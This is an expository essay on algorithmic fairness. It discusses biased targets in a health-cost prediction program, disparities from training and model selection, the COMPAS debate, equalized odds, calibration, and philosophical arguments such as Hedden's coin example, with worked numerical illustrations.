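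The equation also has no term for biased data. If prejudiced managers rated employees unfairly, that would count under the outcome measure, because g would differ from f. Missing cases would count under training. Kleinberg and colleagues accept that data can carry past discrimination, but they hold the people who build the system responsible for relying on that data. So to some extent, people who blame the data and people who blame the design are describing the same gap.

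### A health program that predicted cost

The best-known example of a badly chosen target comes from American health care. Hospitals and insurers run programs that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Because places are expensive, hospitals and insurers use software to decide which patients need them most. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, studied a widely used product at a large academic hospital. They had its inputs, target and scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. The software automatically identified patients for the program if their risk scores were above the 97th percentile, and it referred those above the 55th to their doctors for consideration.

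The software did not use race. It used a patient's insurance claims from one year to predict their total medical costs in the next, which the hospital treated as a measure of need. The cost predictions were about equally accurate for Black and white patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to have medical costs of $5,147 and white patients $4,995. In the top 5 percent, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. But Black patients at the 97th percentile had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, while white patients with the same score had 3.8. Tests also found higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes in Black patients than in white patients with the same score.

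Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, the health system spent an average of $1,801 a year less on Black patients than on white patients, so patients who cost the same were not equally sick. Suppose the system spends $5,000 per condition on white patients and $4,000 on Black patients. A white patient with four conditions and a Black patient with five both cost $20,000, so an algorithm that predicts cost perfectly gives them the same score. The more accurately the algorithm predicts cost, the more reliably it understates the Black patient's illness.

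All the patients had insurance, so lack of cover does not explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poorer patients find it harder to get transport, time off work or child care, and that some Black patients distrust doctors or receive worse treatment from them. They cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to Black or white doctors. Those who saw a Black doctor accepted more of the recommended preventive care. Black patients also had lower costs for surgery and specialists, and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis.

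To estimate how many people this affected, the researchers simulated a correction. They compared white patients above the 97th percentile with Black patients below it and swapped their places whenever the Black patient had more chronic conditions, stopping when the next pair were equally ill. This raised the Black share of patients whom the software would automatically identify for extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

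No hospital could expect to reach 46.5 percent just by changing the target, because the swaps relied on how ill patients turned out to be, which nobody knows in advance. The researchers' other experiment better shows what changing the target can do. They trained new models on the same records, by the same method and again without race, but with different targets. Black patients made up 14.1 percent of the highest-risk group when the target was total cost, and 26.7 percent when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The chronic-conditions model was worse at finding expensive patients. Its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1 percent of all spending, compared with 16.5 percent for the cost model.

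Doctors corrected little of the problem. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 percent were Black. The researchers estimated that the share would have been 18.3 percent if people had been enrolled at random within each band of scores.

Predicting cost was a reasonable choice because one aim of these programs is to save money, sicker patients cost more on average, and costs are easy to find in insurance records. The Society of Actuaries also compared ten widely used products by how well they predicted cost.

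This study can be cited to blame either the design or the data. An earlier abstract on the same software, *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm that Guides Health Decisions* (2019), traces the root cause to the objective and explicitly not to "the procedure for prediction, or the underlying data". It distinguishes the problem from label bias, because the cost figures were accurate but somebody chose the wrong figures to predict. Public Health Post's *Race and Algorithms*, however, blames data "established in conditions of inequity". The harm would have been much smaller if the health system had spent the same on equally ill patients, or if the designers had predicted illness instead of cost. The designers could change only what the software predicted, which is a good reason to call this a design fault. Public Health Post reports that moving away from cost as the only target reduced the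 bias by 84 percent.

### Disparities that grow with balanced data

Obermeyer and colleagues changed the target, but other researchers have kept it, balanced the data and still found that training widens the gap. Neural networks tend to learn simple patterns first. In *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities*, Bell and Sagun (2023) suspected that if one group's cases are simpler, a network might learn those at the other group's expense, even with equal numbers of each.

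Researchers trained a separate network on each group and measured the gap in accuracy, then measured the gap again for one network trained on both groups. The amplification factor is the second gap divided by the first. If the separate networks score 90 and 80 percent, and the gap grows from 10 points to 12 when one network learns both groups, the factor is 1.2.

The first experiments used pictures of animals and objects. In one, the easy "group" was telling flowers from aquatic mammals, and the hard one was telling medium-sized mammals from carnivores. Across 30 such tasks, ResNet-18, a popular network, widened the gap by a factor of 1.19. LeNet, an older and simpler network, narrowed it, with a factor of 0.84, but perhaps only because the simpler networks did badly on everything. ResNet-18's factor peaked at around 1.2 early in training and then fell to just over 1, so a developer who stops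 training early to save time may widen the gap.

Hooker warns that design choices, including training length and the use of differential privacy, can reduce accuracy for groups with little data. Differential privacy adds random noise so that nobody can identify individuals from the data. Stinson notes that the noise can distort the records of unusual people, such as those with disabilities, so heavily that the data no longer represent them.

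Bell and Sagun then trained ResNet-18 to estimate people's ages from photographs. They used the same number of faces for each race, as judged by annotators, and matched the ages, which was close to the remedy LeCun had recommended. The network was still least accurate on faces annotated as Black, and the gap between them and each other group was, with one exception, larger than training on each group separately would have predicted. For faces annotated as white, training on all the groups together narrowed the gaps instead. A developer could hardly have predicted either result by inspecting the data.

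A defender of the data view might answer that the photographs were unequal in something other than number, such as lighting. Bell and Sagun's remedies give this some support. Adding more photographs of Black faces, until there were about 1.6 times as many as in each other group, reduced the gap. Doubling the weight of the existing ones also helped, but less. Their experiments with objects point the other way, because the pairs that were hard to tell apart differed between networks even when the pictures were the same. So how difficult a group is depends on both the pictures and the network.

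### Choosing which model to keep

Developers usually train several versions of a model and keep the one with the best overall score. Forde, Cooper and colleagues (2021), in *Model Selection's Disparate Impact in Real-World Deep Learning Applications*, show how much this choice can matter. They trained CheXNet, a network that looks for signs of disease in chest X-rays, 50 times on the same images, varying only their random order.

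The versions scored almost identically on the usual overall measure, which is the chance that a model ranks a random patient with a given sign of disease above a random patient without it. For any one sign, this score varied by no more than 2.3 percentage points. But the share of cases the models detected differed between men and women by as much as 29 points, and for a single sign, that gap varied by up to 23 points from one version to another. A developer who looks only at the overall score therefore picks one of these gaps without knowing it. Some signs were rare, and the study required only a little over 50 test cases for each sex, so the gaps might be different in a larger group of patients.

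Forde and colleagues also discuss an earlier survey that asked people to choose the fairest of three imaginary models for detecting skin cancer. The first was 94 percent accurate overall, with 89 percent for women and 99 percent for men. The second was 91 percent accurate, with 90 for women and 92 for men, and the third was 86 percent accurate for both. Most people chose the first. Forde and colleagues point out that the second might be better for breast cancer despite its lower overall accuracy, because nearly all the patients are women and it is slightly more accurate for them.

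### Whether an algorithm itself can be biased

Kleinberg and colleagues blame the people who build a system, and say that the algorithm itself has "no intrinsic preference for discrimination". Stinson disagrees in the paper that discusses the Toronto school boards. She argues that people talk past each other because "algorithm" can mean pure mathematics, which cannot be biased, or an entire system in use, which obviously can. She uses the word for something in between, a set of rules for carrying out a particular task, and argues that such rules can be biased even when the data are not.

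One of Stinson's examples is k-means, a standard method for sorting data into clusters. It places a chosen number of centres so that the total distance from each point to its nearest centre is as small as possible. Suppose a town uses this rule to place two clinics along a road. Fifty people live at one end, another 50 live 10 kilometres along, and a minority of 5 live 30 kilometres along. The rule puts one clinic at each of the two large settlements, so the five travel 20 kilometres each, or 100 in total. If the five had their own clinic, the other 100 people would have to share one and would travel 500 kilometres in total. Every address is correct, and the rule takes no account of who anyone is. If the town instead minimised the average journey of the worst-served group, the five would get their own clinic. Stinson cites researchers who made a similar change to k-means, which then gave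 each group its own cluster.

Stinson's main real-world example is the program that set British school-leavers' A-level grades in 2020, after exams were cancelled because of the pandemic. It adjusted teachers' grades to fit each school's past results. If nobody at a school had ever earned the top grade, no pupil there could receive it, however good their own record. Stinson faults the model for letting a school's history limit what an individual could achieve, though she thinks it was reasonable to take that history into account. She does not blame the data, since the program had every school's results, and exam results are arguably less biased than teachers' grades.

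LeCun's point about general-purpose networks is the natural reply. If the settlement of five grew to 50 people and one of the large settlements shrank to five, the same rule would serve the first and neglect the second. Likewise, a rule that minimises average error favours whichever group is larger or easier to predict, regardless of race or sex. Stinson answers that making average accuracy the goal is still a choice, and one that tends to put the majority first. Fazelpour and Danks distinguish the learning algorithm from the model it produces, and add that the same code can be biased at one university and unbiased at another. LeCun's reply works for the learning algorithm in the abstract, but it doesn't excuse someone who uses that algorithm where they know one group is small and mistakes about it are serious.

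The line between logic and data is therefore clear only in simple cases, such as the housing office that sorted an accurate waiting list backwards. Even a shortage of data can be partly a matter of design. In the firm with 900 younger employees and 100 older ones, training produced the rule based on certificates because it was right for more of the staff. If the designers had given the two age groups equal weight, the certificate rule would have scored 70 percent and the experience rule 75 percent, so training would have produced the experience rule without any new data.

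Design also has limits. The company with prejudiced managers could promote people fairly by giving its model only the skills test because its files contained an accurate one. If the files had contained only names and the managers' ratings, no choice of target, features or training method could have identified the competent people the managers had marked down.

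## The view that a fair system spreads its mistakes equally

A system must be shown to be unfair before its data or design can be blamed. Under one popular test, a system that predicts what people will do is fair only if it makes mistakes at the same rate in every group. The test became famous in 2016, when ProPublica applied it to COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending.

### The COMPAS scores in Broward County

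COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10. Northpointe, the company that sold the program, labelled 1 to 4 as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. Race was not an input. Courts in Broward County, Florida, used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial.

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes the method. The reporters obtained the scores of everyone assessed in the county in 2013 and 2014, kept only the people assessed before trial, and searched for them in court records up to April 2016. They counted people as reoffenders if police arrested them again within two years, and they ignored traffic tickets. They counted both medium and high scores as a flag because, according to Northpointe's guide, supervision agencies take more interest in those scores than in low ones.

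| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate (recorded as reoffending) | 51% | 39% |
| Share flagged | 59% | 35% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

Among defendants with no new arrest, COMPAS had flagged 805 of 1,795 who were Black and 349 of 1,488 who were white. Based on these figures, ProPublica's *Machine Bias* said the program was biased against Black people.

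Northpointe replied that COMPAS treated the races alike, because Black and white defendants with the same score were about equally likely to reoffend. ProPublica had itself reported that flags were right about equally often, for 63 percent of the Black defendants flagged and 59 percent of the white defendants. ProPublica answered that this might satisfy the judges who used the scores, but that the scores looked very different to the defendants whom the program had wrongly classed as future criminals.

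Some critics thought ProPublica had flagged defendants at too low a score. When it counted only high scores, the false positive rates fell to 16 percent for Black defendants and 5 percent for white defendants, a proportionally larger gap. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, found unequal error rates across the whole range of cut-offs. She also proved that some inequality in error rates is unavoidable when base rates differ and flags are equally reliable for both groups.

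According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), ProPublica mistakenly kept too many reoffenders in its data, so the overall reoffending rate was 45.1 percent instead of 36.2. The base rates and positive predictive values in the table are therefore too high. The mistake hardly affects the false positive and false negative rates, because the first is calculated only from non-reoffenders and the second only from reoffenders, so neither depends on the proportion of reoffenders in the data.

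### The case for equal error rates

A defendant who will not reoffend has the clearest complaint. On the Broward figures, he has a 45 percent chance of being flagged if he is Black and a 23 percent chance if he is white. Since he will commit no crime whatever his race, supporters of this view see no reason why being Black should nearly double his chance of being flagged. The flags are equally reliable for both races, but this does not help him, because any flag he receives is wrong.

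Chouldechova shows how the difference in error rates leads to unequal punishment. If a court released unflagged defendants at once and held flagged ones for 30 days, Black defendants who would not have reoffended would spend an average of 13.5 days in jail, and white ones 7. The difference is the 30-day penalty multiplied by the gap in false positive rates, or 30 × (0.449 − 0.235) = 6.4 days. Black defendants who would have reoffended would also spend longer in jail than their white counterparts, an average of 21.6 days compared with 15.7.

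In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, Hellman (2020) argues that Northpointe's measure measures the wrong thing. A judge can use a flag's reliability to decide what to believe about a defendant, but what the judge should do also depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. A juror who is 75 percent sure that a man committed an assault should acquit him in a criminal trial, because convicting an innocent person is much worse than freeing a guilty one. In a civil trial, where the two mistakes are about equally bad, the same juror should find him liable. Hellman thinks fairness is mostly about what institutions do to people, so she looks at the mistakes an algorithm makes.

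Hellman's own measure compares the false positive rate with the false negative rate within each group. The legal maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer sets a balance between these two mistakes, and applying it only to white defendants would plainly be unfair. In Broward County, the false positive rate was 1.6 times the false negative rate for Black defendants and about half the false negative rate for white defendants. Airport security strikes the opposite balance from the maxim, accepting many false alarms to avoid missing one attacker, and Hellman says that a court should not "treat blacks like terrorists and whites like Englishmen".

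Aziz Huq, another legal scholar, thinks this comparison is too narrow because it leaves out victims. Much violent crime takes place between people of the same race, so a strict system might do Black people as a whole more good than harm. Hellman replies with the example of an exam that gives low grades to many well-prepared men. Men who never took the exam might then face less competition for jobs, but it would still be unfair to the men who took it. This is a good answer if the question is whether COMPAS treats defendants fairly, but a county deciding whether to use COMPAS at all would still have to think about victims.

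### Equalized odds and equal opportunity

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, gave the view its standard mathematical form. Write A for a person's group (0 or 1), Y for the recorded outcome and Ŷ for the system's decision. In a bail court, Y = 1 means that the person reoffends and Ŷ = 1 that the system flags them. The system satisfies equalized odds if

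Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y) for both y = 0 and y = 1.

The equation requires equal false positive rates when y = 0 and equal true positive rates when y = 1. The true positive rate is the share of reoffenders the system flags, or 100 percent minus the false negative rate.

Equal opportunity is a weaker condition that applies only to people with the favourable outcome. For a bank, let Y = 1 mean that a person would repay a loan and Ŷ = 1 that the bank lends. The condition is then

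Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = 1) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = 1).

Equal opportunity requires that people who would repay a loan have the same chance of getting one in both groups, but it doesn't require this for people who would default. In a bail court, the favourable outcome is staying out of trouble, so equal opportunity requires equal false positive rates, meaning that defendants who would stay out of trouble are wrongly classed as high risk at the same rate in both groups.

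A perfectly accurate system meets both conditions because it makes no mistakes, but it would fail demographic parity whenever the base rates differ. Hardt and colleagues add that a bank could satisfy demographic parity by lending to reliable applicants in one group and unreliable applicants in the other, as long as it lent to the same share of each group.

Equalized odds also limits how far a system can exaggerate a difference between groups. McNamara (2019), in *Equalized Odds Implies Partially Equalized Outcomes Under Realistic Assumptions*, proved that under equalized odds

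gap in the share flagged = (true positive rate − false positive rate) × gap in base rates.

The bracketed term is between 0 and 1 for any useful but imperfect system, so the gap in flags is smaller than the gap in the records. With COMPAS, however, the share flagged differed by 24 percentage points between Black and white defendants, twice the 12-point difference in recorded reoffending.

### How a group's mix of risks affects its error rates

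Unequal error rates do not prove that a system has misjudged anyone. Suppose a court deals with 300 defendants from the east side of a city and 300 from the west side. Each has a true risk of reoffending of 20, 50 or 80 percent, and the system scores them all correctly.

| True risk | East: will reoffend | East: will not | West: will reoffend | West: will not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20 | 80 | 30 | 120 |
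| 50% | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 80% | 80 | 20 | 40 | 10 |
| Total | 150 | 150 | 120 | 180 |

The court flags everyone with a risk of 50 percent or more, wherever they live. It wrongly flags 70 of the 150 people on the east side who will not reoffend, a false positive rate of 47 percent, and 60 of the 180 on the west side, or 33 percent. It misses 13 percent of reoffenders on the east side and 25 percent on the west. This is the pattern ProPublica found, and it arises only because more of the east side's defendants have high risks.

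Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, call this the problem of infra-marginality and conclude that error rates are a poor way to detect discrimination. Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, goes further, arguing that equal false positive rates have nothing to do with fairness. He imagines the organisers of a caving trip who must leave out anyone over six feet tall but know only the length of each person's stride. Because men are taller on average, the organisers might wrongly exclude 40 of the 80 men who are short enough to go, but only 20 of the 100 women who are. They have not overestimated men's height, since a man and a woman with the same stride are equally likely to be too tall.

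A harmless person on the east side can still point out that the court is more likely to flag him than a harmless person on the west side. But the court flags him because it cannot tell him apart from others with his score, and it treats west-siders with that score the same way. Hellman accepts this, writing that the ten-to-one balance is meant for people against whom the evidence is equally strong, while a group's error rates combine strong and weak cases. She therefore concedes that the COMPAS figures do not show that the program weighed mistakes differently by race.

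### Separate thresholds for each group

Hardt and colleagues show how to equalize the error rates without retraining the system. For each group, the designers list the false positive and true positive rates that each possible threshold produces. These pairs form the group's ROC curve when plotted with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the true positive rate on the vertical axis. The court in the example has these options.

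| People flagged | East: false positive rate | East: true positive rate | West: false positive rate | West: true positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 80% risk only | 13% | 53% | 6% | 33% |
| 50% risk and above | 47% | 87% | 33% | 75% |
| Everybody | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

No choice of thresholds gives both sides of the city the same false positive and true positive rates, unless the court flags nobody or everybody. But the court can get rates between those in the table by flagging a random share of the people at one risk level. Plotted on a graph, these rates lie on straight lines between the table's entries, and the two groups' lines cross at a false positive rate of 30 percent and a true positive rate of 70 percent.

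To get there, the court flags everyone with an 80 percent risk. Among people with a 50 percent risk, it flags a random half of the east-siders and a random 88 percent of the west-siders. In total, it flags 45 of 150 non-reoffenders and 105 of 150 reoffenders on the east side, and 54 of 180 non-reoffenders and 84 of 120 reoffenders on the west side. Where both groups can reach several pairs of rates, Hardt and colleagues choose the pair whose mistakes do the least harm. Equal opportunity is simpler, because with a finely graded score it needs only one fixed threshold for each group and no lottery.

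The court now flags 50 percent of east-siders and 46 percent of west-siders, down from 67 and 50 percent under the single threshold. It still makes 180 mistakes in total, but only because flagging a person with a 50 percent risk is as likely to be wrong as releasing them.

The drawback is that two people with the same 50 percent risk now have very different chances of being flagged, depending on where they live. Long points out that this always happens when a designer equalizes false positive rates between groups with different base rates, if the score means the same in both. The group with the lower base rate gets the lower threshold, which helps its members when people want to be flagged. Suppose the county gave cash to everyone COMPAS flagged, to keep them out of trouble. To equalize the false positive rates, it would have to make the money harder for Black defendants to get.

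Hardt and colleagues defend the method by asking who should bear the burden of a system's uncertainty. They tested it on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, counting people as defaulters if they fell at least 90 days behind on any debt. They assumed that a lender profits from a group of borrowers if more than 82 percent of them do not default. With one score threshold for everyone, Black people who would not default were much less likely to qualify for a loan than white or Asian people who would not default. The lender earned 99.3 percent of the highest possible profit with this single threshold, 92.8 percent under equal opportunity, 80.2 percent under equalized odds and 69.8 percent under demographic parity.

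Equalized odds costs the lender so much because the lender has to classify everyone as poorly as it classifies the group with the least informative scores. As a result, creditworthy people in every group find it slightly harder to borrow. Hardt and colleagues see an advantage in making the lender bear this cost, because the lender can reduce it by collecting better information and an applicant cannot. This argument suits banks better than courts, because if a court releases riskier people to equalize its error rates, the harm falls mainly on victims of crime, who cannot improve the score.

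### What unequal error rates are evidence of

Every error rate in the Broward study depends on arrests, an unreliable proxy for offending. Suppose that 250 of the 1,488 white defendants with no new arrest had reoffended without getting caught, and that COMPAS had flagged 131 of them, the same share as among white reoffenders whom police arrested. The actual false positive rate for white defendants would then be 218 out of 1,238, or about 18 percent instead of 23. If Black reoffenders rarely escaped arrest, ProPublica's figures would understate the racial gap in false positive rates. Other patterns of error in the records could make the gap look too large. In either case, a designer who equalized the recorded rates would leave the actual rates unequal.

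Hardt and colleagues warn that their method needs reliable outcome data, and they do not treat a failure to meet equalized odds as proof of unfairness. They compare two imaginary scoring systems. One adjusts its scores by the applicant's group, or by something that reveals it, such as the languages spoken at home. The other uses only wealth, which differs between the groups and directly affects whether people repay. The scores, groups and outcomes can follow exactly the same pattern in both systems, so no test based only on those three can distinguish profiling from the use of a relevant fact.

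Hellman concludes that a large gap in error rates is a reason for suspicion, especially when the group that fares worse has suffered discrimination before. The gap may mean that the records are wrong, or that accurate records reflect an earlier injustice which the decision would make worse. She argues that the gap is a reason to spend money on better records.

She doesn't recommend separate thresholds by race, which she thinks would count as disparate treatment under American law. She would rather make the predictions more accurate, if necessary by using race to determine which other facts the system considers. Unstable housing, for example, might predict reoffending for white people but not for Black people. Suppose the court in the example learned exactly which of the people with a 50 percent risk would reoffend. Under a single threshold, the false positive rate would fall from 47 to 13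 percent on the east side and from 33 to 6 percent on the west. The false negative rates would stay at 13 and 25 percent, because the court had already flagged everyone in the 50 percent group.

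## The view that a fair score means the same for every group

A judge reading a risk score wants to know how likely the defendant is to reoffend, and she cannot learn this from a false positive rate. Northpointe based its defence of COMPAS on this point. On this view, a score is fair if a decision-maker can interpret it without knowing the person's group, and decisions are fair if they treat people of equal risk alike.

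COMPAS roughly meets the first condition for race but not for sex. According to the 2023 revision of Corbett-Davies and Goel's paper, about 55 percent of women in Broward County with a score of 7 reoffended, compared with about 65 percent of men. Women with a 7 reoffended about as often as men with a 5. A judge who detained everyone with a score of 7 or more would therefore detain women at a lower risk of reoffending than men, perhaps without realising it. Wisconsin avoids this by using separate risk tools for men and women, a practice its Supreme Court upheld in 2016. So this view can require a system to take a protected characteristic into account.

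### Calibration and equal predictive value

Write S for a person's score, expressed as a probability, and, as before, Y for the recorded outcome and A for the person's group. The score is calibrated within groups if

Pr(Y = 1 | S = s, A = a) = s for every score s and every group a.

For example, 30 percent of the people in each group who score 30 percent must go on to reoffend. A weaker version requires only that people with the same score reoffend at the same rate in every group, even if that rate differs from the score. This version suits COMPAS, whose scores are not percentages, but it also allows some useless scores. Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that subtracting everyone's true risk from 100 percent would produce a calibrated score in this sense, although the safest people would score highest.

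*An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) treats miscalibration as a matter of degree and measures it at each score by the difference between the groups' outcome rates. For men and women with a COMPAS score of 7, the difference is about 10 percentage points.

Equal predictive value applies to decisions rather than scores. It requires flags to be right equally often in every group, so that Pr(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = a) is the same for every a. Some researchers also require the people who are not flagged to reoffend at the same rate in every group (e.g. Benger and Ligett, 2026, *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*).

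A calibrated score does not guarantee either of these. The court that correctly scored 300 defendants from each side of a city at 20, 50 or 80 percent had perfectly calibrated scores. When it flagged everyone at 50 percent or above, it flagged 200 east-siders, of whom 130 (65 percent) will reoffend, and 150 west-siders, of whom 90 (60 percent) will. Flags are less reliable on the west side only because a smaller share of the people flagged there have an 80 percent risk. The similar gap between Black and white defendants in Broward County therefore does not prove that the scores meant different things for the two groups.

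Benger and Ligett show how to find the best decisions that satisfy both requirements, using lotteries where necessary. This court could satisfy them by flagging another 25 east-siders, chosen at random from the 100 with a 20 percent risk. On both sides, 60 percent of flagged people and 20 percent of unflagged people would then reoffend. But the court would have flagged 25 low-risk people because of where they live. Anyone who wants people with equal risks to be treated alike should ask for calibrated scores and accept that predictive values will differ between groups.

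### Earlier arguments about fair tests

Psychologists argued about the same question half a century ago, when they asked whether entrance and employment tests were fair to Black applicants. The oldest papers Corbett-Davies and Goel cite for formal definitions of fairness are Anne Cleary's from 1968 and Richard Darlington's from 1971. Cleary considered a test biased if a single formula for predicting grades from test scores gave predictions consistently too high or too low for one group. Her standard is close to calibration, applied to grades instead of yes-or-no outcomes.

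Robert Thorndike objected in 1971 that a test could meet this standard and still give a group too few places. He wanted the number selected from each group to be proportional to the number who would succeed. Suppose the 600 people in the court example were college applicants, and their scores were their chances of graduating. A college that admitted only those with an 80 percent chance would take 100 from the first group and 50 from the second. The scores are unbiased by Cleary's standard, but 150 people in the first group and 120 in the second would graduate. Thorndike would therefore want four places for the second group for every five for the first. Darlington compared several such definitions and found that they generally conflict when the groups' average performance differs.

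### One threshold for everyone

Corbett-Davies and Goel derive a single threshold from the costs and benefits of a decision. Let r be the probability that a defendant will commit a crime if released, b the value of preventing that crime and c the cost of detaining someone. Detention always costs c, and it prevents a crime with probability r. Its expected value is therefore rb − c, compared with 0 for release, so detention does more good than harm when

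r > c/b.

If preventing a crime does twice as much good as detaining someone does harm, the court should detain people whose risk is above 50 percent. This threshold does not depend on the person's group. If the court used a threshold of 40 percent for one group and 60 percent for another, it would detain some people in the first group when detention did more harm than good, and release some in the second when detention would have been worthwhile.

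Their 2023 revision applies the argument to diabetes testing, whose benefits and burdens fall almost entirely on the patient. Other researchers had recommended testing anyone with at least a 1.5 percent risk, which covers 81 percent of Asian Americans and 69 percent of white Americans. To test 75 percent of both groups, doctors would have to raise the threshold to 2.2 percent for Asian patients and lower it to 1 percent for white patients. Some Asian patients would then miss a test they needed, and some white patients would be tested unnecessarily.

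A single threshold treats people with equal risk alike only if the scores are calibrated. Corbett-Davies and Goel found that a model using age and body mass index, but not race, underestimates the risk for Asian patients and overestimates it for white patients. A threshold of 1.5 percent on that model's scores corresponds to an actual risk of about 3 percent for Asian patients and about 1 percent for white patients.

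The derivation also assumes that b and c are the same for everyone, but Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that they may differ. For example, detaining a single parent does more harm than detaining someone without children. If that extra harm raised c from 0.5b to 0.7b, the threshold for single parents would be 70 percent. They also cite Huq's suggestion that detaining Black defendants may do more social harm, which could justify a different threshold for them. A university with limited places may value a mixed student body, in which case the benefit of admitting one applicant depends on who else gets in. The case for one threshold is therefore much stronger for a diabetes test than for university admissions, with bail somewhere in between.

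### People, coins and rooms

In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, Hedden (2021) argues that calibration is the only one of eleven statistical standards that fairness might require. He describes a prediction that is obviously fair and checks which standards it breaks, since fairness does not require a standard that a fair prediction can break. Much of the later philosophical debate responds to this paper.

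Hedden imagines a population in which everyone receives a coin at random. The coins are biased to different degrees, and each has a label giving its true chance of landing heads. Everyone then goes at random to room A or room B. An algorithm predicts whose coin will land heads. It uses the chance on the label as the person's score and predicts heads if the score is above 50 percent.

Nobody could predict better than this algorithm does. It ignores which room people are in, and the labels are not a proxy for the room because chance determined both. Hedden concludes that the algorithm is perfectly fair, and in particular that it treats nobody unfairly because of their room.

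He then fills the rooms with 20 people each. In room A, 12 people have coins labelled 75 percent and 8 have coins labelled 12.5 percent. In room B, 10 have coins labelled 60 percent and 10 have coins labelled 40 percent. To keep luck out of the example, he assumes that the coins land in exactly these proportions. Each room therefore has 10 people whose coins land heads, but the algorithm does much better in room A:

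| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| False positive rate ÷ false negative rate | 3 | 1 |
| Heads predictions that are right | 75% | 60% |
| Tails predictions that are right | 87.5% | 60% |
| All predictions that are wrong | 20% | 40% |
| Share predicted to land heads | 60% | 50% |
| Predicted heads ÷ actual heads | 1.2 | 1 |
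| Average score of people who get heads | 69% | 52% |
| Average score of people who get tails | 31% | 48% |

Each row gives a proposed standard of fairness, and the algorithm violates all ten. They include equalized odds, demographic parity, equal predictive value, Hellman's comparison of the two error rates and a ratio much like Thorndike's. The algorithm meets only calibration, because coins labelled 75 percent land heads 75 percent of the time in both rooms. The rooms have equal base rates, so the conflict between the standards doesn't come from unequal base rates, the cause critics usually give. The rooms differ only in how many people have coins close to 50 percent, which are hard to predict.

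The example can rule out every standard on the list except calibration, but it doesn't show that fairness requires calibration. Hedden's argument for calibration is that a miscalibrated score would force a decision-maker to draw different conclusions from the same score depending on the person's group, which seems to amount to treating people differently because of their group. Even so, he says only that fairness "perhaps" requires calibration, and he doubts that calibration is enough. He also accepts that violating the other standards can be evidence of unfairness. The example therefore doesn't refute Hellman's position, since she treats unequal error rates only as evidence of unfairness.

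### Replies to the coin argument

Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *People are not coins*, agree that the algorithm in the example is fair but deny that the conclusion carries over to systems like COMPAS. Tossing a coin a thousand times shows its chance of landing heads, but nobody can release the same defendant a thousand times, so COMPAS has to estimate his risk from what other people did. Viganò and colleagues argue that pricing car insurance by the accidents of people of similar age and sex, rather than by the customer's own driving, fails to treat the customer as an individual. In their view, good results can outweigh this wrong, but perhaps only if the system also spreads the harm of its mistakes proportionately between groups. Equalized odds might then be a condition of fairness for predictions about people, even though it isn't one for coins.

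They argue only that this is possible, and do not claim to know which standard applies. Hedden has a second version of his example that partly meets the objection. In it, the people scored by any calibrated algorithm that predicts reoffending are sent to two rooms at random. The algorithm may well have learned from other people's records, and its error rates may differ between the rooms, but it does not seem unfair to anyone because they are in room B. If using other people's records is wrong, it wrongs the people in both rooms.

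Race differs from room membership in more important ways. Hedden himself says that race has been a basis of oppression and influences the features people have. His example shows that unequal error rates can arise without unfairness, but it gives no reason to think that they did in Broward County.

Other critics challenge the claim that fairness requires calibration. Loi and Heitz (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement*, equate unfairness with wrongful discrimination and think that miscalibration is unfair only in some cases. In their example of miscalibration that is not unfair, a judge uses scores that are miscalibrated between men and women but produce equal false positive and false negative rates. They set up the case so that the judge's decisions do the same average harm to both sexes, and conclude that neither suffers wrongful discrimination.

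*Does calibration mean what they say it means* (Hu, 2024) describes another counterexample, from the philosopher Benjamin Eva. An algorithm scores drivers' risk from their credit records. Among drivers who score 5 percent, the true risk is 3.75 percent for the young and 2.5 percent for the old, so the score overestimates risk more for older drivers. Among drivers who score 10 percent, the error favours older drivers by enough to balance this. Eva concludes that the algorithm is fair to both age groups. Hu replies that this is little consolation to an older driver with a low score, who is safer than a young driver with the same score but is rated no better. The same reply works against Loi and Heitz, whose example also relies on averages.

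Hu's own objection is that a calibrated score does not mean the same thing for every person who receives it. Everyone belongs to many groups, and a score can be calibrated for some of them but not for others. She imagines eight equally large groups of people who all have a risk score of 8 out of 10. Their actual rates of the outcome are:

| | Men aged 35 | Women aged 35 | Men aged 20 | Women aged 20 |
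|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 80% | 80% | 100% | 60% |
| White | 100% | 60% | 90% | 70% |

Among people with a score of 8, the average risk is 80 percent for Black people, white people, 35-year-olds and 20-year-olds, so the score is calibrated by race and by age. It is not calibrated by sex, because the average risk is 92.5 percent for men and 67.5 percent for women. Emily is a 20-year-old white woman with a score of 8. Her risk is 80 percent if we think of her as white, 67.5 percent if we think of her as a woman, and 70 percent if we take her race, sex and age into account. Philosophers call the question of which group to use the reference class problem. Calibration by race answers that question only if race is the right group for everyone, and Hu sees no reason to think it is. The problem does not arise in Hedden's example, because nothing beyond the label is relevant to a person's chance.

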